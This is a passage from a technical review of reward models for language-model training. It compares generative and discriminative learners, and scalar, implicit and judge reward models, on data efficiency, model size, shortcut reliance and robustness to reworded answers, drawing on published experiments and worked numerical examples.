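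Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*, use the same sum of two losses to make a prediction about model size. A small model has to divide its capacity between modeling the text and predicting the label, while a large one can do both. If so, a generative classifier needs to reach a certain size before it works at all.

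The log n result does not carry over to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because a transformer shares its weights across all predictions. Using the number of parameters as n does not work either. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, the discriminative bound would then guarantee nothing, yet reward models of that kind do learn. For transformers, the size prediction is an analogy with the linear case.

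### What pretraining changes

Ng and Jordan's learners are trained from scratch, whereas developers build reward models from language models already trained with a likelihood loss on huge amounts of unlabelled text. This pretraining gives the discriminative learner much of the benefit of unlabelled data, which only the generative learner used to get.

Pretraining may even reverse the prediction that larger scalar reward models need more preference pairs. Such a model mainly has to learn which of its existing features correlate with human preference. A larger pretrained network may already represent whether a step in a calculation is valid, while a smaller one would have to learn this from the preference pairs. The larger network could then need fewer pairs, despite having more parameters.

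A density-ratio reward also benefits from pretraining. Its two language models, p₊ and p₋, start as copies of the same network, so every answer starts with a reward of zero, and fine-tuning only has to teach them how preferred and rejected answers differ. But a larger network can also memorise a small set of answers more easily. The two copies then differ because each has memorised details of its own training answers that have nothing to do with quality.

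### Text classifiers with one, six and twelve layers

*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches in LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word. With 5 to 1,000 examples per class, the generative version did better in almost every case on five of six datasets. With the full training sets of 115,000 to 1.4 million examples, the discriminative version did better on all six.

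With the full training data, a less misspecified generative model also came closer to the discriminative one. Averaged over the six datasets, naive Bayes reached an accuracy of 79.7%, a generative LSTM with a separate network for each class 81.9%, and the discriminative LSTM 85.3%. The generative LSTM, which takes word order into account, thus closed about two fifths of the gap between naive Bayes and the discriminative LSTM. Generative LSTMs also beat naive Bayes on the small training sets, so they kept their advantage there despite being more flexible. Yogatama and colleagues found little difference between networks with 50, 100 and 300 dimensions, but all of these are tiny by current standards.

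Kasa and colleagues tested size more systematically, with transformers of 1, 6 and 12 layers. They trained five designs from scratch on nine datasets for tasks such as sentiment, news topics and hate speech. The amount of training data ranged from 128 examples to the full training set. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 2,835 training runs.

They use "generative" as shorthand for four of the five designs, which differ in ways that matter here:

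- The encoder reads the text and predicts the label, so it is discriminative.
- The label-first model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts one token at a time. It starts from the label and gives the text a probability under each one, as a density-ratio reward does. This is the clearest case of a generative learner in the classical sense.
- The label-last model is autoregressive too, but predicts the label after the text. It resembles a judge model with an added likelihood loss.
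- The masked model learns to fill in hidden tokens, and gets the label by filling in that position.
- The diffusion model learns to recover text and label from versions with more and more tokens hidden. It approximates their joint distribution, then fills in the label.

The two regimes did not appear with one layer: all five designs were close to random guessing on small training sets, and only the encoder kept improving as the data grew. With six layers, the diffusion model was best on small training sets and the encoder overtook it on large ones. With twelve layers, both the label-first and the diffusion model beat the encoder on small training sets, and their lead shrank with more data. On the full datasets, the label-first model was again behind the encoder, and the masked model did best.

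The failure at one layer fits the idea that a generative classifier needs a minimum capacity. The results at twelve layers fit the classical trade-off, but they don't show that the generative learner's higher asymptotic error disappears as models grow. The largest models had only about 110 to 160 million parameters.

Differences in training time weaken the comparison on small datasets. Kasa and colleagues trained the encoder for 30 passes through the data, the autoregressive models for up to 100, and the diffusion model for 200,000 updates. With 128 examples in batches of 32, 30 passes are only 120 updates, so the encoder may have done worse partly because its training stopped too early.

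Kasa and colleagues also corrupted the test texts by either deleting random tokens or replacing them with random ones. The table gives the share of tokens they had to corrupt before a model's score dropped by 10%, averaged over the datasets. A higher figure means the model tolerates more noise.

| Design | Deletion, 6 layers | Deletion, 12 layers | Replacement, 6 layers | Replacement, 12 layers |
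|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 47.8% | 51.1% | 37.8% | 32.2% |
| Label-first | 46.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Label-last | 51.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Masked | 46.7% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 53.3% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |

Kasa and colleagues single out the label-first model as highly sensitive to noise. It did worse than the encoder and the diffusion model in all four columns, but the masked model was less robust to deletion than the label-first model at twelve layers, and the label-last model was less robust to replacement at both sizes. Kasa and colleagues suggest that random tokens hurt the label-last model more because it predicts the label directly from the corrupted text, whereas the label-first model starts from a clean label.

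Size had no consistent effect on the gap between the encoder and the label-first model. From six layers to twelve, the gap grew from 1 percentage point to 13 for deleted tokens but shrank from 8 points to 3 for replaced tokens. Larger models' calibration, or how closely their predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies, was no better and sometimes worse. In a reward model, poor calibration distorts the differences between rewards even when the ranking is right.

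### Do larger generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Shortcuts such as length are a much bigger problem for a reward model than random noise. Li and colleagues tested generative classifiers on five standard benchmarks where shortcuts fail at test time. They used diffusion models for the four image benchmarks and a label-first autoregressive model for the text benchmark, CivilComments. They trained all the classifiers from scratch. In the table, "ordinary" accuracy is accuracy on data like the training data, and "shifted" accuracy is accuracy on a new domain, on the group of examples with the lowest accuracy, or on both.

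| Benchmark | Task and shift | Standard discriminative classifier: ordinary / shifted | Generative classifier: ordinary / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird, on an unusual background | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair, where gender misleads | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
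| FMoW | Satellite images from later years, worst region | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifiers had the highest shifted accuracy on all five datasets. Their lead was smaller against discriminative methods designed to resist shortcuts, the best of which reached 68.9% on CelebA and 58.1% on CivilComments. On CivilComments, the dataset closest to reward modelling, the generative classifier lost 11 points of ordinary accuracy.

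To find out why the generative classifiers did better, Li and colleagues measured the gradient from individual training examples on CivilComments. For the discriminative classifier, the gradient soon vanished on examples that the shortcut explained, then faded on the others too, as it does with a preference loss. For the generative classifier, the gradient stayed about the same size for both groups.

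They also tested whether learning to predict text just gives a network better features, by training the same autoregressive architecture with three objectives. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the model predicted only the label, 35.4% when it predicted the text and then the label, and 61.4% when it predicted the text from the label. Adding a text loss to a discriminative learner therefore did not improve robustness, though it had helped the reward models of Yang and colleagues. This is probably because Yang and colleagues started from a pretrained network with features worth preserving, while these classifiers started from random weights.

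Li and colleagues varied the size of their generative classifiers on three benchmarks. Larger models did significantly better on both ordinary and shifted data in FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon17, a model 5.5 times as large did worse on slides from the new hospital, and Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on limited data. Larger discriminative image classifiers did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW they improved only with the first increase in size.

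These results favour generative learners as size grows, but only if they have enough data, because a likelihood loss does not prevent a large model from overfitting. On the image benchmarks, the two kinds of classifier differed in size, among other things. The generative one had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative one had 26 million. In the main comparison on CivilComments, the generative classifier had 42 million parameters and the discriminative one had 67 million, so the generative classifier's advantage there can't come from being larger.

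A simulation by Li and colleagues shows when the advantage reverses. They compared linear discriminant analysis, which is generative, with logistic regression, which is discriminative. Each example had one core feature, one shortcut feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. When the core feature separated the classes perfectly, discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the core feature was noisier and could predict the label only about 95% of the time by itself, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers prefer whichever features agree with the label most consistently. In preference data, where annotators often disagree about quality, a formatting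 habit may agree with the label more consistently than any feature related to quality.

Performance also depends on the type of generative model. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, built an image classifier from an autoregressive model, which predicts an image as a sequence of tokens. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its accuracy was 89.3%, close to the 91.9% of ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network. On sketches of the same classes, its accuracy fell to 34.0%, compared with 45.5% for ResNet-50 and 53.7% for a diffusion classifier, which is also generative.

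Across five shifted test sets, the autoregressive classifier had a noticeable advantage only on ImageNet-A, where it scored 10.0% and ResNet-50 scored 2.0%. ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, which makes the baseline score unusually low, and some other discriminative models reached 14% to 22%. Chen and colleagues conclude that diffusion classifiers are probably robust because they learn to remove noise, not because of the generative objective itself.

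Denoising can't be the whole explanation, because the CivilComments classifier was autoregressive and still resisted shortcuts. But language models are normally autoregressive too, so the results from diffusion models are weak evidence about a density-ratio reward. Chen and colleagues' comparison also shows that discriminative classifiers can benefit from extra capacity. ResNets improved on all five shifted sets as they grew from 18 layers to 101, for example from 26% to 37% on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions.

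### Reward models of different sizes

A search of papers published since June 2025 found no study that trains density-ratio and Bradley–Terry reward models on the same preference pairs at several model sizes. Such a study would directly test the size prediction.

Researchers have trained discriminative models of several sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trains scalar reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trains judge models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Despite the paper's title, these judges are discriminative in the classical sense because they learn to predict a verdict.

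Among reward models with a published scaling curve, POLAR is the closest to a density-ratio reward (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*). It is based on the idea that a reward measures how the answers of a desired policy differ from those of the current one. In pretraining, the reward model is given a reference answer from one policy and is trained to score a second answer from the same policy higher than an answer from a different policy. Human rankings are used only afterwards, during fine-tuning.

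POLAR is a discriminative learner, because both stages use a Bradley–Terry loss and never model the distribution of any policy's answers. It avoids the shortage of labels in a different way, since the policy that wrote each answer is always known during training. Dou and colleagues can therefore add data as the model grows, whereas the classical prediction assumes a fixed amount.

They trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the loss on held-out data as

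loss = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

where N is now the number of parameters. Doubling the size lowers the loss by 2.9%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 9.3%. From the smallest model to the largest, the formula gives a fall from about 0.42 to 0.37, where guessing would give 0.69. The fit is close, but the formula can't hold for ever. It falls towards zero, whereas two policies sometimes write the same answer, and no reward model can tell those answers apart.

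This loss measures how well the model distinguishes policies rather than how well it predicts human preferences. On preference tests, versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters scored about the same, although the larger one was better for training policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that RewardBench scores are already near the maximum and don't always predict how useful a reward model is in training.

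Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, measured size on human preferences directly. They trained scalar reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using readers' votes as labels. Each model saw every pair only once, which limits memorisation. They then tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets of three kinds:

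- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer contains a planted error or misses the question, the loss fell steadily with more training data at all three sizes.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics and code, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any set. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all of them.
- On subjective tests, which use the general preferences of people or of GPT-4, more training data did not lower the loss at any size. The two larger models also performed about equally well.

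Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Many of these labels favour long or heavily formatted answers, and the larger models relied less on length and formatting. When they adjusted the scores for these features, the largest model did better than the middle one on human labels, but still slightly worse on GPT-4's labels. Even after the adjustment, the loss did not fall with more training data, and they do not explain why.

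Their measurements show a discriminative learner relying less on length as it trains. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed roughly level, while the second kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of data. Length is an imperfect cue, so the exceptions keep supplying a gradient that corrects the model. A cue that fits every pair, as in the earlier bullet-point example, provides no such correction. Larger models depended less on length throughout training, but they still relied on it more than the voters did.

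Another experiment in the same paper comes close to testing whether extra parameters hurt when preference data are limited. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on three public datasets, with and without the StackExchange training. The table shows the models' average accuracy on eight objective tests.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 72B | 7B after StackExchange | 72B after StackExchange |
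|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 67.3% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 68.1% | 72.2% | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 72.4% | 78.1% | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The larger model was better even with 7,000 pairs, contrary to the simple classical prediction. But without the StackExchange training, its advantage grew from about 2 points with the smallest dataset to 4 and then 6 with the larger ones. After that training, the advantage was about 5 points with all three. This suggests that a larger discriminative model needs more preference data to make full use of its size, although the three datasets also differ in content and quality. On the RMB benchmark's harmlessness test, however, the larger model scored slightly lower with all three datasets without the StackExchange training.

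Smaller studies also find diminishing returns. *CodeScaler* (2026), which trains reward models for code, reports 78.8% on RM-Bench with 1.7 billion parameters, 82.9% with 4 billion and 84.1% with 8 billion. *SoliReward* (2025) scores generated videos with reward models of up to 14 billion parameters. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by up to 5 points. Going from 8 to 14 billion added little, and the gap between the scores of good and bad videos shrank on unfamiliar data. *SoliReward* suggests that the largest model was overfitting and needed more data, which is the kind of harm that classical theory predicts.

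## Why do implicit reward models misjudge reworded answers?

Scalar and implicit reward models are both discriminative in the classical sense. When they share the same loss, preference pairs and starting language model, any difference in their rankings must come from how the reward is read out, which is through a linear head in the scalar model and token probabilities in the implicit one. Razin, Lin and colleagues made this comparison and found that training ties an implicit reward to the exact words of the training answers, so a good answer can lose reward just because it uses different words.

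### How one training step moves each reward

Take a single gradient step on a pair with winner w and loser l, and ask how the reward of some third answer, y, changes. Razin and colleagues calculate this with the hidden representations frozen, so that only the last layer learns. In a scalar model, that layer is a weight vector u, and the reward is the inner product ⟨u, h(y)⟩, where h(y) is the hidden representation of the prompt and answer. With learning rate η, the step adds η · g · (h(w) − h(l)) to u. Here g = σ(r(l) − r(w)) is the factor that fades as the model learns the pair. It follows that

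change in r(y) = η · g · ⟨h(y), h(w) − h(l)⟩

The reward of a response y rises if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. The wording of y affects this change only through the representation. Suppose the representation has two entries, agreement and formality, with the winner at (1, 0.5) and the loser at (−1, 0.5). In units of η · g, the reward rises by 1.6 for a casual paraphrase of the winner at (0.8, −0.3) and falls by 1.6 for a casual paraphrase of the loser at (−0.8, −0.3).

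In an implicit model, the last layer consists of the token vectors that produce the logits. The reward is a sum over tokens, so the change compares every token of y with every token of the two training answers:

change in r(y) ≈ η · g · β² · [ Σ ρ(yₖ, wⱼ) · s(yₖ, wⱼ) − Σ ρ(yₖ, lⱼ) · s(yₖ, lⱼ) ]

Here s is the inner product of the hidden representations just before the two tokens, which measures how similar their contexts are. The coefficient ρ has no counterpart in the scalar model:

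ρ(a, b) = (1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0) − P(a in b's context) − P(b in a's context) + overlap

The overlap is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's probability in one context times its probability in the other. The coefficient is never negative when the two tokens being compared match. When they differ, it is most negative if each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms.

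Consider the winner "In my view, the answer is yes" and the loser "My judgement: no", with the paraphrases "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". To keep the sums short, look only at the last word, treat all contexts as equally similar, and use invented probabilities:

| Context | yes | certainly | no | nope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and its paraphrase | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
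| Loser and its paraphrase | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

For "certainly", the coefficient with "yes" is −0.30 − 0.50 + 0.36 = −0.44, and the coefficient with "no" is −0.02, so the reward changes by −0.44 + 0.02 = −0.42. The same calculation for "nope" gives a rise of about 0.35. An answer that repeats "yes" in a similar context gains 0.38. Training on a pair that favours agreement has therefore lowered the reward for "certainly", which also agrees, and raised it for "nope", which disagrees.

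Implicit reward models misjudge reworded answers because raising the probability of a word such as "yes" lowers the probability of competing words, and the strongest competitors are often synonyms. Scalar models avoid this problem, as do judge models that score an answer by the probability of "Yes", because their reward depends on the answer mainly through the hidden representation.

### What the theorem proves

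Razin and colleagues prove this for a simple case. The hidden representations stay frozen, every training answer is one token long, and both models can fit the training pairs perfectly. The reference model is the implicit model's starting point, and the learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge. The test answers are also single tokens, and none of them appear among the training answers.

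Under these conditions, both models reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training, however good its hidden representations are. Each gradient step changes only the vectors of tokens that appear in the training answers, so for a given prompt, the logits of unseen tokens never change. The rewards of two unseen tokens therefore stay equal, and a tie counts as half right.

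The scalar model eventually ranks every test pair correctly that the maximum-margin solution ranks correctly. This follows from Soudry and colleagues' result on the direction in which the weights grow. This ranking guarantee helps only if the hidden representations place unseen good answers on the same side as the training winners, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

The exact 50% result assumes that the representations are frozen. In the earlier example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", training changed the hidden representation, and "Yes" became more likely although it was in neither answer. A real implicit model can therefore learn something about unseen tokens, which may help or hurt its judgments. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the whole network adds terms to the formulas that are hard to interpret, so they tested the prediction by training all the parameters.

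The theorem also concerns new answers rather than new prompts. Razin and colleagues contrast it with Im and Li's proof that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to new prompts when the possible answers stay the same.

### Reworded answers in experiments

The first experiment closely followed the example above. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four winning answers that agreed and four losing ones that disagreed. They trained both kinds of reward model from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested them on the original answers and on paraphrases.

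Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On the paraphrases, the scalar models were right every time, while the implicit models were right on about 2% of pairs. Models that had learned nothing about the new words would score about 50%, so training had given the implicit models the opposite preference, as negative coefficients predict. The result held for other learning rates and values of β. But the experiment is an extreme case, because it used only a few short stock phrases and the training answers had almost no variety.

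For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained each one on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and separately on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to mathematics problems. Both kinds of reward model fitted more than 99% of their training pairs. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers or translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand, and 39 kept the original meaning.

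The table gives static accuracy, averaged over the six models and three random seeds. RewardBench is the broader benchmark mentioned earlier, and the paper uses its mathematics and code parts.

| Test pairs | UltraFeedback training: scalar | UltraFeedback training: implicit | RewardMATH training: scalar | RewardMATH training: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
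| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After UltraFeedback training, the scalar models did better than the implicit models on all four versions of the UltraFeedback test, but they were already about 11 points ahead on the original answers. Paraphrasing lowered both types' scores by about the same amount, 6.5 points for the scalar models and 6.7 for the implicit models, and translation lowered the scalar models' scores more. This differs slightly from Razin and colleagues' conclusion that implicit models are less robust to rewording.

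Razin and colleagues explain this by pointing out that ordinary test answers are also a kind of rewording, because they resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. This explanation fits their theory, but it means the paraphrased and translated tests add little evidence beyond the ordinary test.

The largest gap came after training on RewardMATH, when the scalar models scored 98.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and the implicit models scored 51.5%. Razin and colleagues treat the move from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a change of wording within one subject. The datasets may also differ in another way, since the scalar models scored slightly higher on the RewardBench pairs than on held-out RewardMATH pairs.

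When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit models did as well as the scalar models or better. After training on general chat, they led by 22 points on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and by 8 on code. After training on mathematics, they led by 14 on code, but the scalar models did better on the same RewardBench mathematics pairs. Razin and colleagues do not explain the implicit models' advantage on new subjects. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence, but these gaps are much larger.

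Razin and colleagues ran two further tests that rule out simpler explanations for the gap. An implicit reward uses the hidden representations of every token in the answer, whereas a standard scalar model uses only the last token's, so they trained a scalar model on the average across all tokens. They also trained an implicit model without the reference model. The gap remained in both tests.

### Does the gap change with size?

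Six language models and three seeds give 18 comparisons per test set, each between a scalar and an implicit model with the same starting point. After training on UltraFeedback, the scalar model won all 18 comparisons on both the original test answers and the paraphrases. It won 16 on the Spanish translations, with two ties, and 13 on the French ones, with three ties. On code, the implicit model won 13 and tied the other five.

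Scalar reward models therefore had an advantage over implicit ones on ordinary and paraphrased chat answers at every size from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but had none on code at any size. These counts don't show whether the gap narrows as models grow. Comparing the six models doesn't settle this either, because they come from three families that also differ in pretraining. The experiment with the largest reversal only tested models up to 1.5 billion parameters.

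The theory gives no clear reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger models. The coefficient ρ depends on next-token probabilities, and a larger model still has to divide probability among synonyms. More varied training data seems a more direct remedy, since an answer can gain reward from words it shares with some of the preferred answers in training.

### Does an implicit reward model have to learn to generate?

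A competing explanation relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is why DPO often produces worse policies than RLHF with a separate reward model. A scalar reward model only has to check answers, but an implicit reward model is also a policy, so it might seem to need to learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them.

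Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank answers correctly without becoming much better at writing correct ones. They multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then δ higher than that of every incorrect one, so the new model ranks every such pair correctly. But its chance of writing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), which is about 7.4 when β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts, the new model does so about seven times in a million.

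The limit is informative only when the margin δ is small relative to β. With β = 0.01 and δ = 1, the factor is e^100, which is large enough to allow any improvement. The proof also shows only that such a model exists, and training may not find it.

They therefore tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained models on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route as the winner and one invalid route as the loser. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, but none of the routes sampled from them, one for each training and test network, was valid. In a network with a single such cycle, a random ordering of the points is valid about once in 180,000 tries, so the models may have been no better than chance at generating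 routes.

This is strong evidence against the claim that an implicit reward model must be able to generate correct answers in order to rank them, but it does not refute the original argument about policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between checking and generating may explain why DPO's policies are often worse, because a policy has to write answers as well as rank them.

### When the reward or the policy is misspecified

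Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the policies that RLHF and DPO would produce with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty, the objective both methods share. How the two policies compare depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy model can represent the best policy.

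An invented example shows all four cases. The three possible answers, a, b and c, have true rewards of 3, 0 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. The best policy gives answer a 91% of the time and has a value of 2.00.

Now restrict the policy so that the log-probabilities of a, b and c must be equally spaced. It can no longer favour a while treating b and c alike. A restricted reward model has the same limitation, with equally spaced scores. The table gives the value of each resulting policy:

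| | Unrestricted reward model | Restricted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted policy | RLHF 2.00, DPO 2.00 | RLHF 1.80, DPO 2.00 |
| Restricted policy | RLHF 1.96, DPO 1.80 | RLHF 1.80, DPO 1.80 |

With a restricted policy, DPO has to fit three comparisons with one number, the spacing. The tie between b and c pulls the spacing towards zero, and the preference for a pulls it up. DPO settles on 1.18, at which the policy writes answer a 71% of the time. RLHF first learns the true rewards and then finds the best available policy, which has a spacing of about 2.67 and writes answer a 93% of the time. That policy writes b and c so rarely that treating them unequally makes little difference. DPO's loss can't account for this, because it weights the comparison of b and c by how often the reference model produces that pair.

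If only the reward model is restricted, DPO does better than RLHF, because RLHF trains its policy on the wrong scores and DPO skips that step. If the reward model and the policy have the same limitation, the two methods produce the same policy.

Shi and colleagues prove that these orderings hold generally, although the gaps can be zero. They also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the current policy's answers during training. When only the policy is misspecified, online DPO never beats RLHF and sometimes does no better than ordinary DPO. When the reward model and policy share the same limitation, online DPO can beat both. When both are misspecified in different ways, either RLHF or DPO can perform better.

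Shi and colleagues argue that a language model policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores finished answers, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so its probability for each token has to reflect how good the possible continuations are. Suppose that, under the reference model, a first token leads to an answer with a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, the best policy must treat that token as worth log(0.5 · e² + 0.5 · e⁰), or about 1.43. The policy needs such a value for every unfinished answer, and these values depend on the reference model as well as the reward. This might explain why an early RLHF system could use a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

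They tested the predictions with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by freezing everything except its last block and linear head. As predicted, RLHF did better with a weak policy and DPO did better with a weak reward model. But in the weak-policy test, RLHF used the true reward instead of learning it from comparisons. Developers never have the true reward, so this gave RLHF an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

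### How many comparisons does each method need?

With limited data, the number of features also matters. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse a reward that is linear in d_R features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to a normalising constant. They measure how much true reward each policy loses compared with the best possible one, this time without subtracting the KL penalty. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the features, the losses after n comparisons are

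RLHF: β · K + √(d_R / n)

DPO: β · K + d_P / (β · n)

Here K is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference model. Lowering β reduces the first term for both RLHF and DPO, but it increases DPO's second term. DPO's loss is lowest when β is near √(d_P / n), where the loss is also about √(d_P / n). With 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 reward features and 4,000 policy features, the data-dependent loss is about 0.1 for RLHF, and the lowest loss for DPO is about 0.2.

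The DPO result requires that the policy's features can express everything the reward's features can. Unless some reward features are redundant, the policy then has at least as many features as the reward, so the comparison favours either RLHF or neither method.

If the true reward isn't linear in the features, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove. DPO's additional error is β times the KL divergence between the best policy of the assumed form and the best policy of any form. Nika and colleagues conclude that a developer can control this error by lowering β, but the divergence can grow as β falls. The closed form for the optimal policy implies that this error equals the value lost by restricting the policy to the assumed form. Lowering β removes that loss only if some policy of this form comes close to the highest true reward. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues'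 finding that neither method always performs better when both models are misspecified.

Shi and colleagues also show that RLHF can need less data even when both models have d features and neither is misspecified. In their example, answers have two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. A scalar reward model that uses this sparsity can reach an error on the order of k · log d / n from n samples. The implicit reward has to include the value of what might follow the first token, which can depend on all d features, so its error is at least on the order of d / n.

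The contrast resembles Ng and Jordan's result for naive Bayes, except that both learners here are discriminative. The advantage comes from the information that most features are irrelevant, not from modelling how answers are distributed.

The advantage may also be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, the formulas would differ by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constants. The faster rate also requires searching over subsets of features, which is computationally hard. The guaranteed error of an estimator that is practical to compute shrinks only like √(k · log d / n). The lower limit on DPO's error applies once n is around d² or more, and at those sample sizes this weaker guarantee does not prove an advantage over DPO.

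Razin and colleagues raise a related objection, that the result requires an unusual reward model and an estimation method designed for that reward. Developers normally train scalar reward models without a sparsity constraint.

Shi and colleagues also trained scalar and implicit reward models from the same GPT-2 network on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons. The scalar models outperformed the implicit ones as the amount of data fell. This fits the theory about sparse rewards, but dependence on exact words would produce the same pattern, because a smaller dataset covers fewer ways of wording a good answer.

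## Are reward models that write a verdict more robust than those that output a score?

On fixed test sets, judge models usually rank unfamiliar answers more accurately than scalar reward models trained on the same preference pairs. But judge models can also rely on shortcuts, and better training pairs reduce the scalar models' disadvantage. Both designs are discriminative in the classical sense, meaning that neither models how answers are distributed, so any difference between them must come from the read-out, the form of the input or the training data.

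### From a verdict to a number

Two groups established the design of reward models that write a verdict in 2024. Zhang and colleagues used the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the reward, either directly or after the model wrote out a check. Mahan and colleagues had a judge compare two answers and write its reasons before choosing one, as *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes.

A language model spreads its probability over every token, so developers usually keep only the two verdicts. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the reward is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This equals σ(Z(Yes) − Z(No)), where Z is a token's logit. Each logit is the inner product of the hidden representation h with that token's vector u, so

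Z(Yes) − Z(No) = ⟨u(Yes) − u(No), h⟩

A judge that gives its verdict immediately is therefore a scalar reward model with a logistic function on top. It differs from an ordinary scalar model in that its input ends with a question about the answer and its head starts from two pretrained token vectors instead of random weights. The designs differ more when the judge writes reasoning first, because h then also depends on that reasoning.

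A log-loss on the verdict is enough to train a judge that answers immediately. Training a judge to write out its reasoning first is harder because no dataset contains the ideal written check of each answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, follow Zhang and colleagues in having another language model write the checks. They discard every check whose verdict contradicts the known label, then train the judge to reproduce the rest word for word.

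Many developers have since moved from imitation to reinforcement learning. *IRPM* (2026) names RM-R1, RRM and J1 as examples, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach mainstream. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and each one receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Training subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight judgments are right, each right one gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in a judgment receives the same credit, so a correct verdict also reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

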